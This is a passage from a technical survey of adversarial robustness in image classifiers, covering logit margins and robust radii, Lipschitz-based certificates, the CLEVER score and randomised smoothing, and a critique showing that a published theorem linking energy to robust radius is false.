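Equal spacing of the weights makes the margin a good measure of distance in feature space, but the robust radius is a distance between images. To connect the two, Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesise that the feature layers of a margin-consistent model act locally as an isometry, a map that preserves distances up to a constant factor $\kappa$. If $x'$ is the nearest input with a different prediction, this means

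$$\|x - x'\|_p = \kappa\, \|h(x) - h(x')\|_p.$$

The feature layers of the CIFAR models turn 3,072 pixel values into a shorter vector, so they can't preserve every distance, but the hypothesis only requires them to preserve distances in directions that lead straight to the boundary. If $\kappa$ is the same for all inputs, and $h(x')$ is also the nearest boundary point in feature space, then $r(x) = \kappa\, m(x)/c$. The radius is then proportional to the margin, so both rank the inputs in the same order. In the first-order formula, this corresponds to the slope being the same everywhere.

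Ngnawé and colleagues tested the two links separately, using the adversarial images FAB had found. On the 17 well-behaved CIFAR-10 models, tau was 0.66 to 0.83 between radius and feature distance, and 0.69 to 0.82 between feature distance and logit margin. These figures fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, because tau measures only order. Feature layers that stretched long distances more than short ones could produce an equally high tau without being an isometry.

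The same test suggests that the exceptions fail at different links. In the DyART model, the link between radius and feature distance (0.49) is weaker than the link between feature distance and margin (0.64). In the model from Ding and colleagues, the link between feature distance and margin is the weaker one (0.46, against 0.57).

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found that adversarial training on handwritten digits narrows the gaps between logits, partly by shrinking all the logits. If the radius is roughly the margin divided by the slope, a model can have narrower margins and larger radii only if its slopes have fallen proportionally more than its margins. Small slopes would not make a model margin-consistent unless they were also similar from one image to the next, or varied in a way that preserved the ranking.

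For the same reason, a bound on the slope does not imply margin consistency. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, then $m(x) \le L\, r(x)$, because the margin is zero at the boundary. With $L = 10$, an image of radius 0.1 can have any margin up to 1, and an image of radius 0.2 can have any margin up to 2. Margins of 0.9 and 0.3 satisfy these limits but rank the images in the wrong order. Ngnawé and colleagues make this argument for networks in general. The inequality is still useful for certificates, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents it alongside their notion of input margin.

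Very long training might also destroy the ranking. When training continues well past zero training error, networks approach a state called neural collapse, in which all images in a class have nearly the same features. The weight vectors also become equally spaced, which ought to help the margin rank radii. But if all images in a class had exactly the same features, they would also have the same margin, so the margin could no longer rank them. Ngnawé and colleagues note that collapse is never complete in practice, and that the remaining differences from the class average carry the information about the radius. They leave open how much of this information survives as a model gets closer to collapse.

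### Thresholds differ between models

The margin threshold that Ngnawé and colleagues needed to catch 95% of the images with a radius of at most 8/255 ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and from 1.36 to 3.42 across the CIFAR-100 models. The models at 1.20 and 11.04 are both ResNet-18s, a standard convolutional network, and differ mainly in how they were trained. An image with a margin of 5 on both would be classed as robust on the first and fragile on the second.

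Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, remove such differences in logit scale by dividing the margin by $\varepsilon \|\nabla m(x)\|_q$, the largest drop that a linear approximation predicts for a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. The result is the first-order radius estimate in multiples of $\varepsilon$. But the gradient requires a backward pass, so this score cannot be computed from the logits alone.

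An engineer should therefore reset the threshold after retraining a model. Computing tau on the attacked sample used to set the threshold would also show whether the model is like the two exceptions before anyone relies on its margins.

Ngnawé and colleagues also tested whether their thresholds flag FAB's adversarial images. On each model they list, at least 99% of these images had margins below the threshold. This is an easy test, because FAB looks for points on the boundary, where the margin is zero. An attacker who knew about the threshold could push the image further into the wrong class. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future research.

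### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 images

Robust accuracy normally requires an attack on every test image. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a shortcut that uses the margin:

1. Pick 500 test images at random and estimate their radii with FAB.
2. Find the margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy on those 500 images.
3. Apply the threshold to all 10,000 images, and count those that the model classifies correctly with a margin above it.

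They repeated this with ten random subsets per model and compared the results with the AutoAttack figures on RobustBench. The average error was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on the 17 well-behaved CIFAR-10 models and 0.8 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-100. The exceptions had average errors of 14.7 points (the model from Ding and colleagues) and 11.1 points (DyART).

Attacking the 500 images and reporting the share that the model still classifies correctly would be simpler and almost as accurate. Sampling theory predicts that its average error would be about 1.7 points on the 17 CIFAR-10 models and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. The margin method's average errors are about 1.5 and 1.3 points. The simpler method would also work on the exceptions, because it does not depend on the margin. The margin method is therefore more useful as evidence that the margin tracks the radius than as a new way to measure robust accuracy.

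The margin may be more useful for comparing groups of images, since a sample of 500 contains only about 50 from each CIFAR-10 class. Robustly trained models often protect some classes better than others. In a margin-consistent model that Ngnawé and colleagues examined, the margins also reflected the differences in radius between classes, and tau remained high within each class. In the model from Ding and colleagues, tau varied widely from class to class, so comparing classes by their margins would be misleading.

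### Later uses of the margin

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues apply the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. Their classifier combines features from many small patches into one vector per slide and assigns the slide to a tumour subtype. They treat slides with a small logit margin as brittle and give them more weight in training. Across 143 slides, they report a tau of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, which they present as support for margin consistency.

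However, their tau compares the logit margin with the distance to the boundary in feature space. For a linear last layer, that distance is just the margin divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. A high tau would show that the weight vectors are about equally spaced, but it would not measure how much a slide must change before the prediction does. A replication would have to attack the slides and compare the margins with the resulting radii.

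Researchers also use the margin to choose which training images to perturb during adversarial training, and *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it as a common measure for this purpose. In this setting, the margin is usually the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so it is negative for misclassified images.

Logit margins are less clearly useful for training than for ranking. Xu and colleagues compared TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, with a version that weights images by their logit margins. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 54.3% without the weights and 50.1% with them. The weighting scheme, rather than the margin, may have caused the drop, but a score that ranks images well in a trained model is not necessarily useful during training.

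## The view that logits need a bound on the slope

A logit margin can rank images well by robust radius without guaranteeing a radius for any one of them. Researchers who work on certification want a proof for each input, and the margin can supply one only together with a limit on how fast the logits change.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by comparing two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56, a convolutional network, has a logit margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The other network has a built-in limit on its slope. Its certificate guarantees a robust radius of about 0.24, at least three times that of the ResNet, although this corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, which is 30 times smaller.

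### From a slope bound to a radius

Suppose the logits as a whole have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant $L$, so that a perturbation $\delta$ moves the vector of logits by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turn this into a certificate. Let $a$ be the predicted class and $k$ any rival, and let $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_k$ be the changes in their logits. The lead of $a$ over $k$ changes by $\Delta_a - \Delta_k$, and

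$$|\Delta_a - \Delta_k| \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_k| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_k^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The factor $\sqrt 2$ covers the worst case, in which one logit falls exactly as much as the other rises. The lead over every rival starts at $m(x)$ or more, so no rival can catch up while $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$ is below $m(x)$. Therefore

$$r_2(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

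The logits 4, 2 and 1 have a margin of 2. The radius is then at least 1.41 if $L = 1$, at least 0.07 if $L = 20$, and at least 0.0014 if $L = 1{,}000$. Without a value for $L$, a margin of 2 is compatible with any positive radius. The same argument works for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, with 2 in place of $\sqrt2$ and $L$ measured in that norm.

The margin is zero wherever the top two classes tie, so a bound on its slope limits how close the nearest tie can be to the input. Energy can't replace the margin in this argument because a tie can occur at any energy.

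A different problem with softmax confidence is that it changes when all logits are divided by a constant, even though the radius and the certificate stay the same. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point this out in *LiST* while studying temperature scaling, a common method that uses this rescaling to make a model's confidence better match its accuracy. For example, halving the logits 4, 2 and 1 lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63, and doubling them raises it to 0.98.

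A sharper version of the bound gives each rival its own constant. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove that

$$r_p(x) \ge \min_{k \ne a} \frac{f_a(x) - f_k(x)}{L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference $f_a - f_k$. In the linear example from the start, where the true radius was 0.6, the logits as a whole have $L = 6.54$, so the simpler bound gives only 0.22. The constants for the differences are 1 for class B and 5 for class C. The sharper bound is therefore the smaller of 2/1 and 3/5, which is exactly 0.6.

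### Why the bound is often weak

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so researchers usually multiply the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU, it is 1.

The product of the layers' constants is a valid bound but often far too large, because one layer may barely stretch the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two coordinates by 10 and leave the second alone, and after a ReLU, the next layer might multiply the second by 10 and leave the first alone. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they stretch no input direction by more than 10. The certified radius is therefore ten times smaller than it could be.

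Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on a small image classifier with ordinary training. The median certificate was 0.012, while the median perturbation that DeepFool found was 0.97. Most of this gap came from multiplying the layer constants, which gave a product about 40 times the largest slope they found anywhere. Replacing that global slope with the largest slope near each image would have improved the certificates by only another 13%, leaving them 1.8 times smaller than the DeepFool perturbations.

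*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) tightens the product using the fact that a ReLU never decreases. The method splits each ReLU into a linear part with slope 1/2 and a remainder with a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. For the linear part, it multiplies the two neighbouring matrices before taking a norm. In the two-layer example, this gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 100 = 55$ instead of 100. The bound is never worse than the plain product.

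Another option is to prove a bound that holds only near one input. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) finds ReLUs that are certain to stay inactive for all small perturbations of the input and drops them from the weight matrices. The smaller matrices stretch vectors less, which typically improves the constant by a factor of two to three, a small gain compared with a gap of 80.

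### The CLEVER score

Weng and colleagues chose to estimate the slope near an input instead of proving a bound on it. If $L_k$ is the largest slope of $f_a - f_k$ within distance $R$ of the input, the sharper bound above still holds, except that it can't certify more than $R$. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates $L_k$ from sampled gradients:

1. Draw batches of random points within distance $R$ of the input, and compute the norm of the gradient of $f_a - f_k$ at each.
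2. Keep the largest norm from each batch.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima, and take the limit as the estimate of $L_k$.
4. Divide the lead over class $k$ by the estimate, and take the smallest result over all rivals.

The method needs only gradients, so it runs on large ImageNet networks such as Inception-v3 that exact verifiers can't handle. Weng and colleagues found that the scores broadly agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

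But the score is not a certificate. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The score is likely to be too large, which is the unsafe direction, because random sampling can easily miss the steepest point. If the margin is 2 and the true largest slope is 20, the bound is 0.1. An estimated slope of 10 gives 0.2, and an adversarial example may lie between those two distances.

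Goodfellow's counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels before it enters the network. The network behaves almost as before and is just as easy to fool, but its gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore treats the logits as constant and rates the model as very robust. The staircase has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and Weng and colleagues intended CLEVER only for functions that have one. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps gives the function a Lipschitz constant, but if the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's random samples will still almost always miss them.

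*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) responds by replacing such a staircase layer with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and tests this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. It also adds a version of the score based on curvature. The substitution works if the evaluator knows about the staircase, but Goodfellow's broader worry is about cases nobody notices. For example, units can be so saturated that the computer rounds their gradients to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

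### Training for margin and radius together

Training can make the provable bound much more useful. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every logit except the correct one when computing the loss, where $c$ is the radius they want to certify. The loss is then low only if the correct class leads by more than that amount, which training can achieve by widening the margin or reducing $L$.

On the small classifier, the median certificate rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation DeepFool used to fool the ordinary model. The certificates also became tighter, with a median gap of 1.72 between the certificate and the DeepFool perturbation. The accuracy of a larger network for photographs of house numbers fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Under an attack of size 0.5, its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for the ordinary version. Its certificates were still small, with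 a median of about 0.03.

To enlarge the margin and the radius together, Fazlyab and colleagues add a penalty on small radii to the cross-entropy loss, as Xu and colleagues do in DyART. DyART estimates each image's distance to the boundary by an iterative search, which can overstate the radius. Fazlyab and colleagues instead use the sharper Lipschitz bound, so the quantity they increase is always a lower bound on the radius.

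The minimum over rivals depends on only one rival at a time, so they replace it with a smooth version that includes them all:

$$\underline r_t(x) = -\frac1t \log \sum_{k \ne y} \exp\!\left(-t\,\frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{L_k}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $t$ controls the smoothing. The smooth version never exceeds the exact minimum and falls short of it by at most $\log(K-1)/t$. With ten classes and $t = 20$, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.11.

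### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Many researchers now build the bound into the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The certified radius is then the logit margin divided by $\sqrt2$, which can be computed in one forward pass.

The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. A layer that shrank its input would also satisfy the limit, but after many such layers the margins would be tiny. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training. Penalising non-orthogonal matrices is simple but leaves them only nearly orthogonal. Another method uses a formula to turn unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$ is orthogonal for any square matrix $\theta$. A third method keeps every optimiser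 step within the set of orthogonal matrices.

Some standard components don't fit this scheme. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies the input by itself, so its slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) also do without convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of its channels.

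Dividing every margin by the same constant doesn't change their order, so these certificates rank images exactly as the margins do. The slope limit adds a guaranteed distance. The certificate equals the true radius only in special cases. With two classes, for example, they are equal if the score's slope is exactly 1 all the way to the boundary, and researchers have designed networks called signed distance classifiers to approach this. Wherever the slope is smaller, the true radius is larger than the certificate.

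Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several values of $L$. The table shows their results in percent. The average confidence is calculated from the accuracy and calibration error they report. The attack is AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, and certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a certificate of at least 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
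|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 1$ | 63.1 | 40 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| $L = 4$ | 78.2 | 65 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| $L = 16$ | 85.5 | 82 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7 | 88 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6 | 94 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 98 | 0.3 | none |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 95 | 61.9 | none |

Average confidence is a poor guide to which of these networks is more robust. The network with $L = 1$ has an average confidence of 40% and certifies 56% of the images. The one with $L = 128$ has an average confidence of 94% and certifies almost none. Certifying an image at radius 36/255 requires a logit margin of 0.2 when $L = 1$ and 25.6 when $L = 128$.

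A missing certificate doesn't mean an image is fragile, either. With $L = 128$, a third of the images withstood an attack more than three times as large as the distance the network failed to certify. The adversarially trained model, which has no certificates, did best under attack.

The value of $L$ affects the results through the loss. Dividing all logits by $L$ would give any of these networks a constant of 1 with the same predictions and certificates, but it would change the cross-entropy, which depends on the size of the logits. A network with a large $L$ can achieve wide margins, and so a low loss, while the boundary stays close to the images, whereas a network with a small $L$ has to move the boundary away, even if that means misclassifying more images.

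### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies among the Lipschitz networks they compare. The earlier model in the table is BRONet, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Data | Certified radius | BRONet | LipNeXt |
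|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2 / 78.3 | 92.7 / 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6 / 49.1 | 63.6 / 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 45.5 / 35.0 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3 / 40.7 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 41.0 / 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, bounding the slope now reduces clean accuracy only slightly. LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, close to the 93.0% of the ordinary network that Chiron and colleagues trained. But LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and needed extra training images from a diffusion model. Its certified accuracy also falls to 55.8% at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), which is smaller than the usual test size of 0.5.

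The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet. A ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, classifies about 76% of the images correctly, compared with 57% for LipNeXt, which has two billion parameters. Certifying a radius of 1 lowers clean accuracy to 41%. LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a point at a radius of 36/255, although only BRONet was trained with generated images.

These $\ell_2$ certificates guarantee little in other norms. A distance of 36/255 allows every value of a CIFAR-10 image to change by only about 0.65 brightness steps, compared with eight in the usual $\ell_\infty$ test.

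The guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. Power iteration, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates $L$ and inflates the certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) recommends methods that approach it from above. Brau and colleagues describe an exploit in which a published certifier certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. They add that the low-precision arithmetic in LipNeXt's training could also affect its constant.

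### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a slope bound without restricting the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any base classifier into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, labels each copy with the base classifier, and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up.

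A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so the question is how many votes class A can lose. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base classifiers with the same $p_A$, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, this boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the input. After the shift, the share of votes for A is still at least

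$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument, the share for B is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. Class A keeps its lead as long as the first expression exceeds the second. Solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives the certified radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is about 0.64. No method can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the base classifier could be the one with the flat boundary.

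Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Later researchers proved that $\Phi^{-1}$ of each class's vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The transformed vote shares serve as logits, and the noise level $\sigma$ sets the bound on their slope.

However, $p_A$ is how often the base network chooses class A under noise, not a softmax confidence. A network might give A a confidence of only 0.51 on every noisy copy, and $p_A$ would still be 1. It might also be 99% confident in A on the clean image but choose another class for most of the noisy copies. Putting the softmax confidence into the formula would therefore not certify a radius. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the base network may still have an adversarial example very close to the same image.

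Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it from random samples. If the classifier assigns all of 100,000 noisy copies to A, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 1.9 when $\sigma = 0.5$. Hu and colleagues say that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image and has up to a 0.1% chance of giving a wrong certificate. Unlike a single margin, smoothing therefore doesn't provide a proxy that is quick to compute.

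But smoothing works with large networks and certifies larger distances. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. LipNeXt certified 22.4% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%, though its certificates don't depend on sampling. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches to $\ell_2$ certification.

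Later versions of smoothing use a diffusion model to remove the noise before an existing classifier labels the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model's estimate of the noise is inaccurate, so the classifier receives images slightly different from those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand this error raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

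### Distance estimates near the boundary

Distance estimates for an ordinary network can also come with a guarantee, but only close to the boundary. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) compute the gradient at the input and follow it in a straight line until the prediction changes. Unlike the first-order ratio of margin to slope, this finds a point on the boundary, so the distance to it is at least the true radius. For several classes, they can search for the boundary with each rival class separately and take the shortest distance.

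The estimated distance may be too long, because the gradient at the input need not point to the nearest part of the boundary. They prove that the error stays within a known limit for every input in a band around the boundary. The band's width depends on the network's first and second derivatives. The band is wide where the boundary is nearly flat and the slope changes little. For an input inside the band, the estimated distance and the error limit together give a lower bound on the radius. The estimate is never too short, so any input whose estimated distance is less than the band's width must lie inside the band.

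This covers the most fragile inputs, the ones a detector needs to find. But using it requires knowing how wide the band is. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues estimated the width from data, then ran strong attacks and found no adversarial example closer than their lower bounds. Bounds based on an estimated width have the same weakness as CLEVER, though, because an unusually curved part of the boundary could make the true band narrower than the estimate.

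## Whether the proof linking energy to the radius holds

Qiu and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.8 that energy falls as the robust radius grows. The theorem is false as stated, and their proof fails even under the extra assumptions in their appendix. They first argue that energy falls as the logit margin widens, which has the wrong sign, and then that the radius grows with the margin, which ignores differences in slope. Better algebra could not make the theorem true, because one can change a classifier's energies arbitrarily without moving its decision boundary.

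Qiu and colleagues published the theorem in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference 2026. Apart from the steps credited to other papers, the checks below are direct calculations from the definitions, not results from a published critique.

### The sign of the bound

Write $L$ for the largest logit, $m$ for the logit margin and $K$ for the number of classes. The proof starts by rewriting the energy exactly as

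$$E = -L - \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat y} e^{-(L - f_j)}\Big).$$

Every gap $L - f_j$ is at least $m$, so the sum is at most $(K-1)e^{-m}$. This gives

$$-L - \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-m}\big) \;\le\; E \;\le\; -L.$$

The algebra is correct up to this point. With $L$ fixed, the left-hand side rises as the margin widens, but Qiu and colleagues say that it falls. It rises because a wider margin makes $e^{-m}$ smaller, which makes the logarithm smaller, and the logarithm has a minus sign in front of it. For example, the logits (5, 4) have a margin of 1 and an energy of −5.31, while the logits (5, 0) have a margin of 5 and a higher energy, −5.01. With two classes the left-hand side equals the energy, so a loose bound can't explain the error.

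An identity from earlier research on energy makes the error easier to see. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed that the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Rearranged, this is

$$E = \log(\text{confidence}) - L.$$

The proof assumes that $L$ is fixed, which implies that energy and confidence rise together. The remark after Theorem 3.8 instead links high energy with low confidence.

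Logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, is a counterexample. It computes one score $z = w \cdot x + b$, which is equivalent to using the logits $(z, 0)$. For every input in the second class, $z$ is negative and the largest logit is 0, so $L$ is fixed. The slope is the same everywhere, so the first-order estimate of the radius is exact. All the proof's assumptions hold for these inputs, yet energy rises with the radius. It is −0.049 at $z = -3$ and −0.007 at $z = -5$, which is farther from the boundary.

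With three or more classes, even the reverse of the theorem is false. The bound rises with the margin, but the energy depends on every gap between the top logit and the others, not just the smallest. The logits (5, 4, 4) have a margin of 1 and an energy of −5.55. The logits (5, 4.5, −10) have a margin of 0.5 but a higher energy, −5.47, because their third logit contributes almost nothing to the sum. So with $L$ fixed, the margin still does not determine which of two inputs has the higher energy.

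Fixing $L$ also removes most of the variation that makes energy useful, because the energy can then vary by at most $\log K$, or 2.3 with ten classes. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs on a CIFAR-10 image and on a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, while the confidences were 1.0 and 0.99. By the identity above, nearly all of the 4.08 difference in energy comes from $L$.

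### The two-class case

Qiu and colleagues treat two classes separately and do reach the sign they want. They write the logits as $m/2$ and $-m/2$, so that

$$E = -\log\big(2\cosh(m/2)\big), \qquad \frac{dE}{dm} = -\tfrac12 \tanh(m/2) < 0.$$

The calculation is correct, but the largest logit is now $m/2$, which grows with the margin and so contradicts the assumption that $L$ is fixed. The proof presents the rewriting as a shift made without loss of generality. Such a shift preserves the prediction and the confidence, which depend only on differences between logits, but it changes the energy.

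The table shows the same two inputs under three conventions. Their margins are 1 and 5 throughout, and their confidences are 0.73 and 0.99.

| Convention | Input with margin 1 | Input with margin 5 | Energy as the margin widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits, both with $L = 5$ | (5, 4), energy −5.31 | (5, 0), energy −5.01 | Rises |
| Largest logit subtracted | (0, −1), energy −0.31 | (0, −5), energy −0.01 | Rises |
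| Mean logit subtracted | (0.5, −0.5), energy −0.81 | (2.5, −2.5), energy −2.51 | Falls |

Subtracting the largest logit $L$ moves the energy by a constant only if all inputs have the same largest logit. Otherwise it is not the harmless change the appendix describes, because it can change which inputs have higher energy. For example, the logits (3, 2) and (6, 1) have energies −3.31 and −6.01. After subtracting 3 from the first pair and 6 from the second, the energies are −0.31 and −0.01, so the order is reversed.

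Subtracting the mean from the logits gives the sign the theorem needs, but E2A computes energy from the raw logits. A valid proof for centred logits would therefore apply to a different quantity from the one E2A raises and lowers.

### Common shifts and the general claim

The table shows one case of a more general problem. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that adding any value $c(x)$ to all the logits of an input $x$ leaves the class probabilities unchanged, even if the value differs between inputs. As with a constant shift, every robust radius stays the same, but the energy changes from $E(x)$ to $E(x) - c(x)$.

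Since $c$ is arbitrary, so is the new energy. Adding $c(x) = E(x) - T(x)$ to the logits gives every input $x$ an energy of $T(x)$, for any function $T$. If $T$ is the robust radius, the new classifier makes the same predictions as the original, but its energy equals the radius and so increases with it. This gives a counterexample for any classifier whose radii vary, so no proof that energy decreases as the radius increases in all classifiers can be correct.

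Some of these shifts are routine. The last layer of many programs outputs the logarithms of the class probabilities, which is the same as subtracting $\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$ from every logit. The exponentials of the outputs then sum to one, so the energy is zero for every input, whatever its radius. In logistic regression, inputs with $z = 3$ and $z = -3$ are equally far from the boundary, but their energies are −3.05 and −0.05.

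Grathwohl and colleagues use this freedom by adding a term to the training objective that depends on the shift and raises the model's density on real images. Ordinary cross-entropy training does not directly constrain the shift. Even a well-trained density describes how common an input is rather than how far it lies from the boundary.

This also explains how energy can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs without measuring the radius. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, Liu and colleagues found that using energy instead of confidence cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted by a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. Energy adds $L$ to the information in confidence, and a common shift can change $L$ without affecting any radius. In trained networks $L$ may still be correlated with the radius, but that would result from training rather than from the definitions.

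### From the margin to the radius

The last step of the proof uses the first-order estimate, $r \approx m / \text{slope}$, to conclude that the radius always increases with the margin. This conclusion holds only if the slope is the same for every input.

A classifier with a single input coordinate shows how the link between energy and radius can fail. Its score is $8x$ when $x$ is positive and $0.5x$ when $x$ is negative, and the sign of the score determines the class, so the only decision boundary is at zero. The input $x = 0.5$ has a margin of 4 and a radius of 0.5, while $x = -2$ has a margin of 1 and a radius of 2. Even with the logits centred, which gives the proof its desired sign, the energies are −2.02 and −0.81, so the input with the larger radius has the higher energy.

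The input with the wider margin has the larger estimated radius only if the ratio of the two margins exceeds the ratio of the two slopes. If the margins are 2.2 and 2, a slope 10% steeper at the first input produces a tie, and an even steeper one reverses the order. The estimate is a poor guide to the order of inputs with similar margins unless their slopes are also very similar.

The proof also switches between two definitions of the margin. The first-order estimate uses the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, while the energy argument uses the predicted class's logit minus the runner-up's. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the third class is correct. The first definition gives a margin of −3 and the second gives 2. The definitions agree for correctly classified inputs, but the theory is supposed to explain test graphs that the network misclassifies. Taking the absolute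 value doesn't help, because the first-order estimate then gives the distance at which the correct class's logit would match the predicted class's, and another class may overtake the predicted class at a smaller distance.

### Conditions under which energy does fall

Centring the logits by subtracting their mean removes the problem of common shifts. With two classes, it also makes energy fall as the margin widens. With three classes, a wider margin can still come with higher energy. For example, the logits (2, 1, −3) and (1.2, −0.6, −0.6) both have a mean of zero. The first set has a margin of 1 and an energy of −2.32, while the second has a wider margin of 1.8 and a higher energy of −1.49. This can happen because one very low logit pulls the mean down, so centring raises all the others and lowers the energy.

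The effect can be larger with ten classes. Suppose a classifier's highest logit for an image is for cat, the dog logit is 0.1 lower, and the other eight are 10 lower than the cat logit. The centred energy is −8.65. For a second image, the top logit is 5 above the other nine, and the centred energy is −4.56. The first image looks much safer because its energy is lower, although its margin is 50 times smaller.

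A true version of the theorem needs three conditions:

1. The logits are centred.
2. All the logits except the largest are equal.
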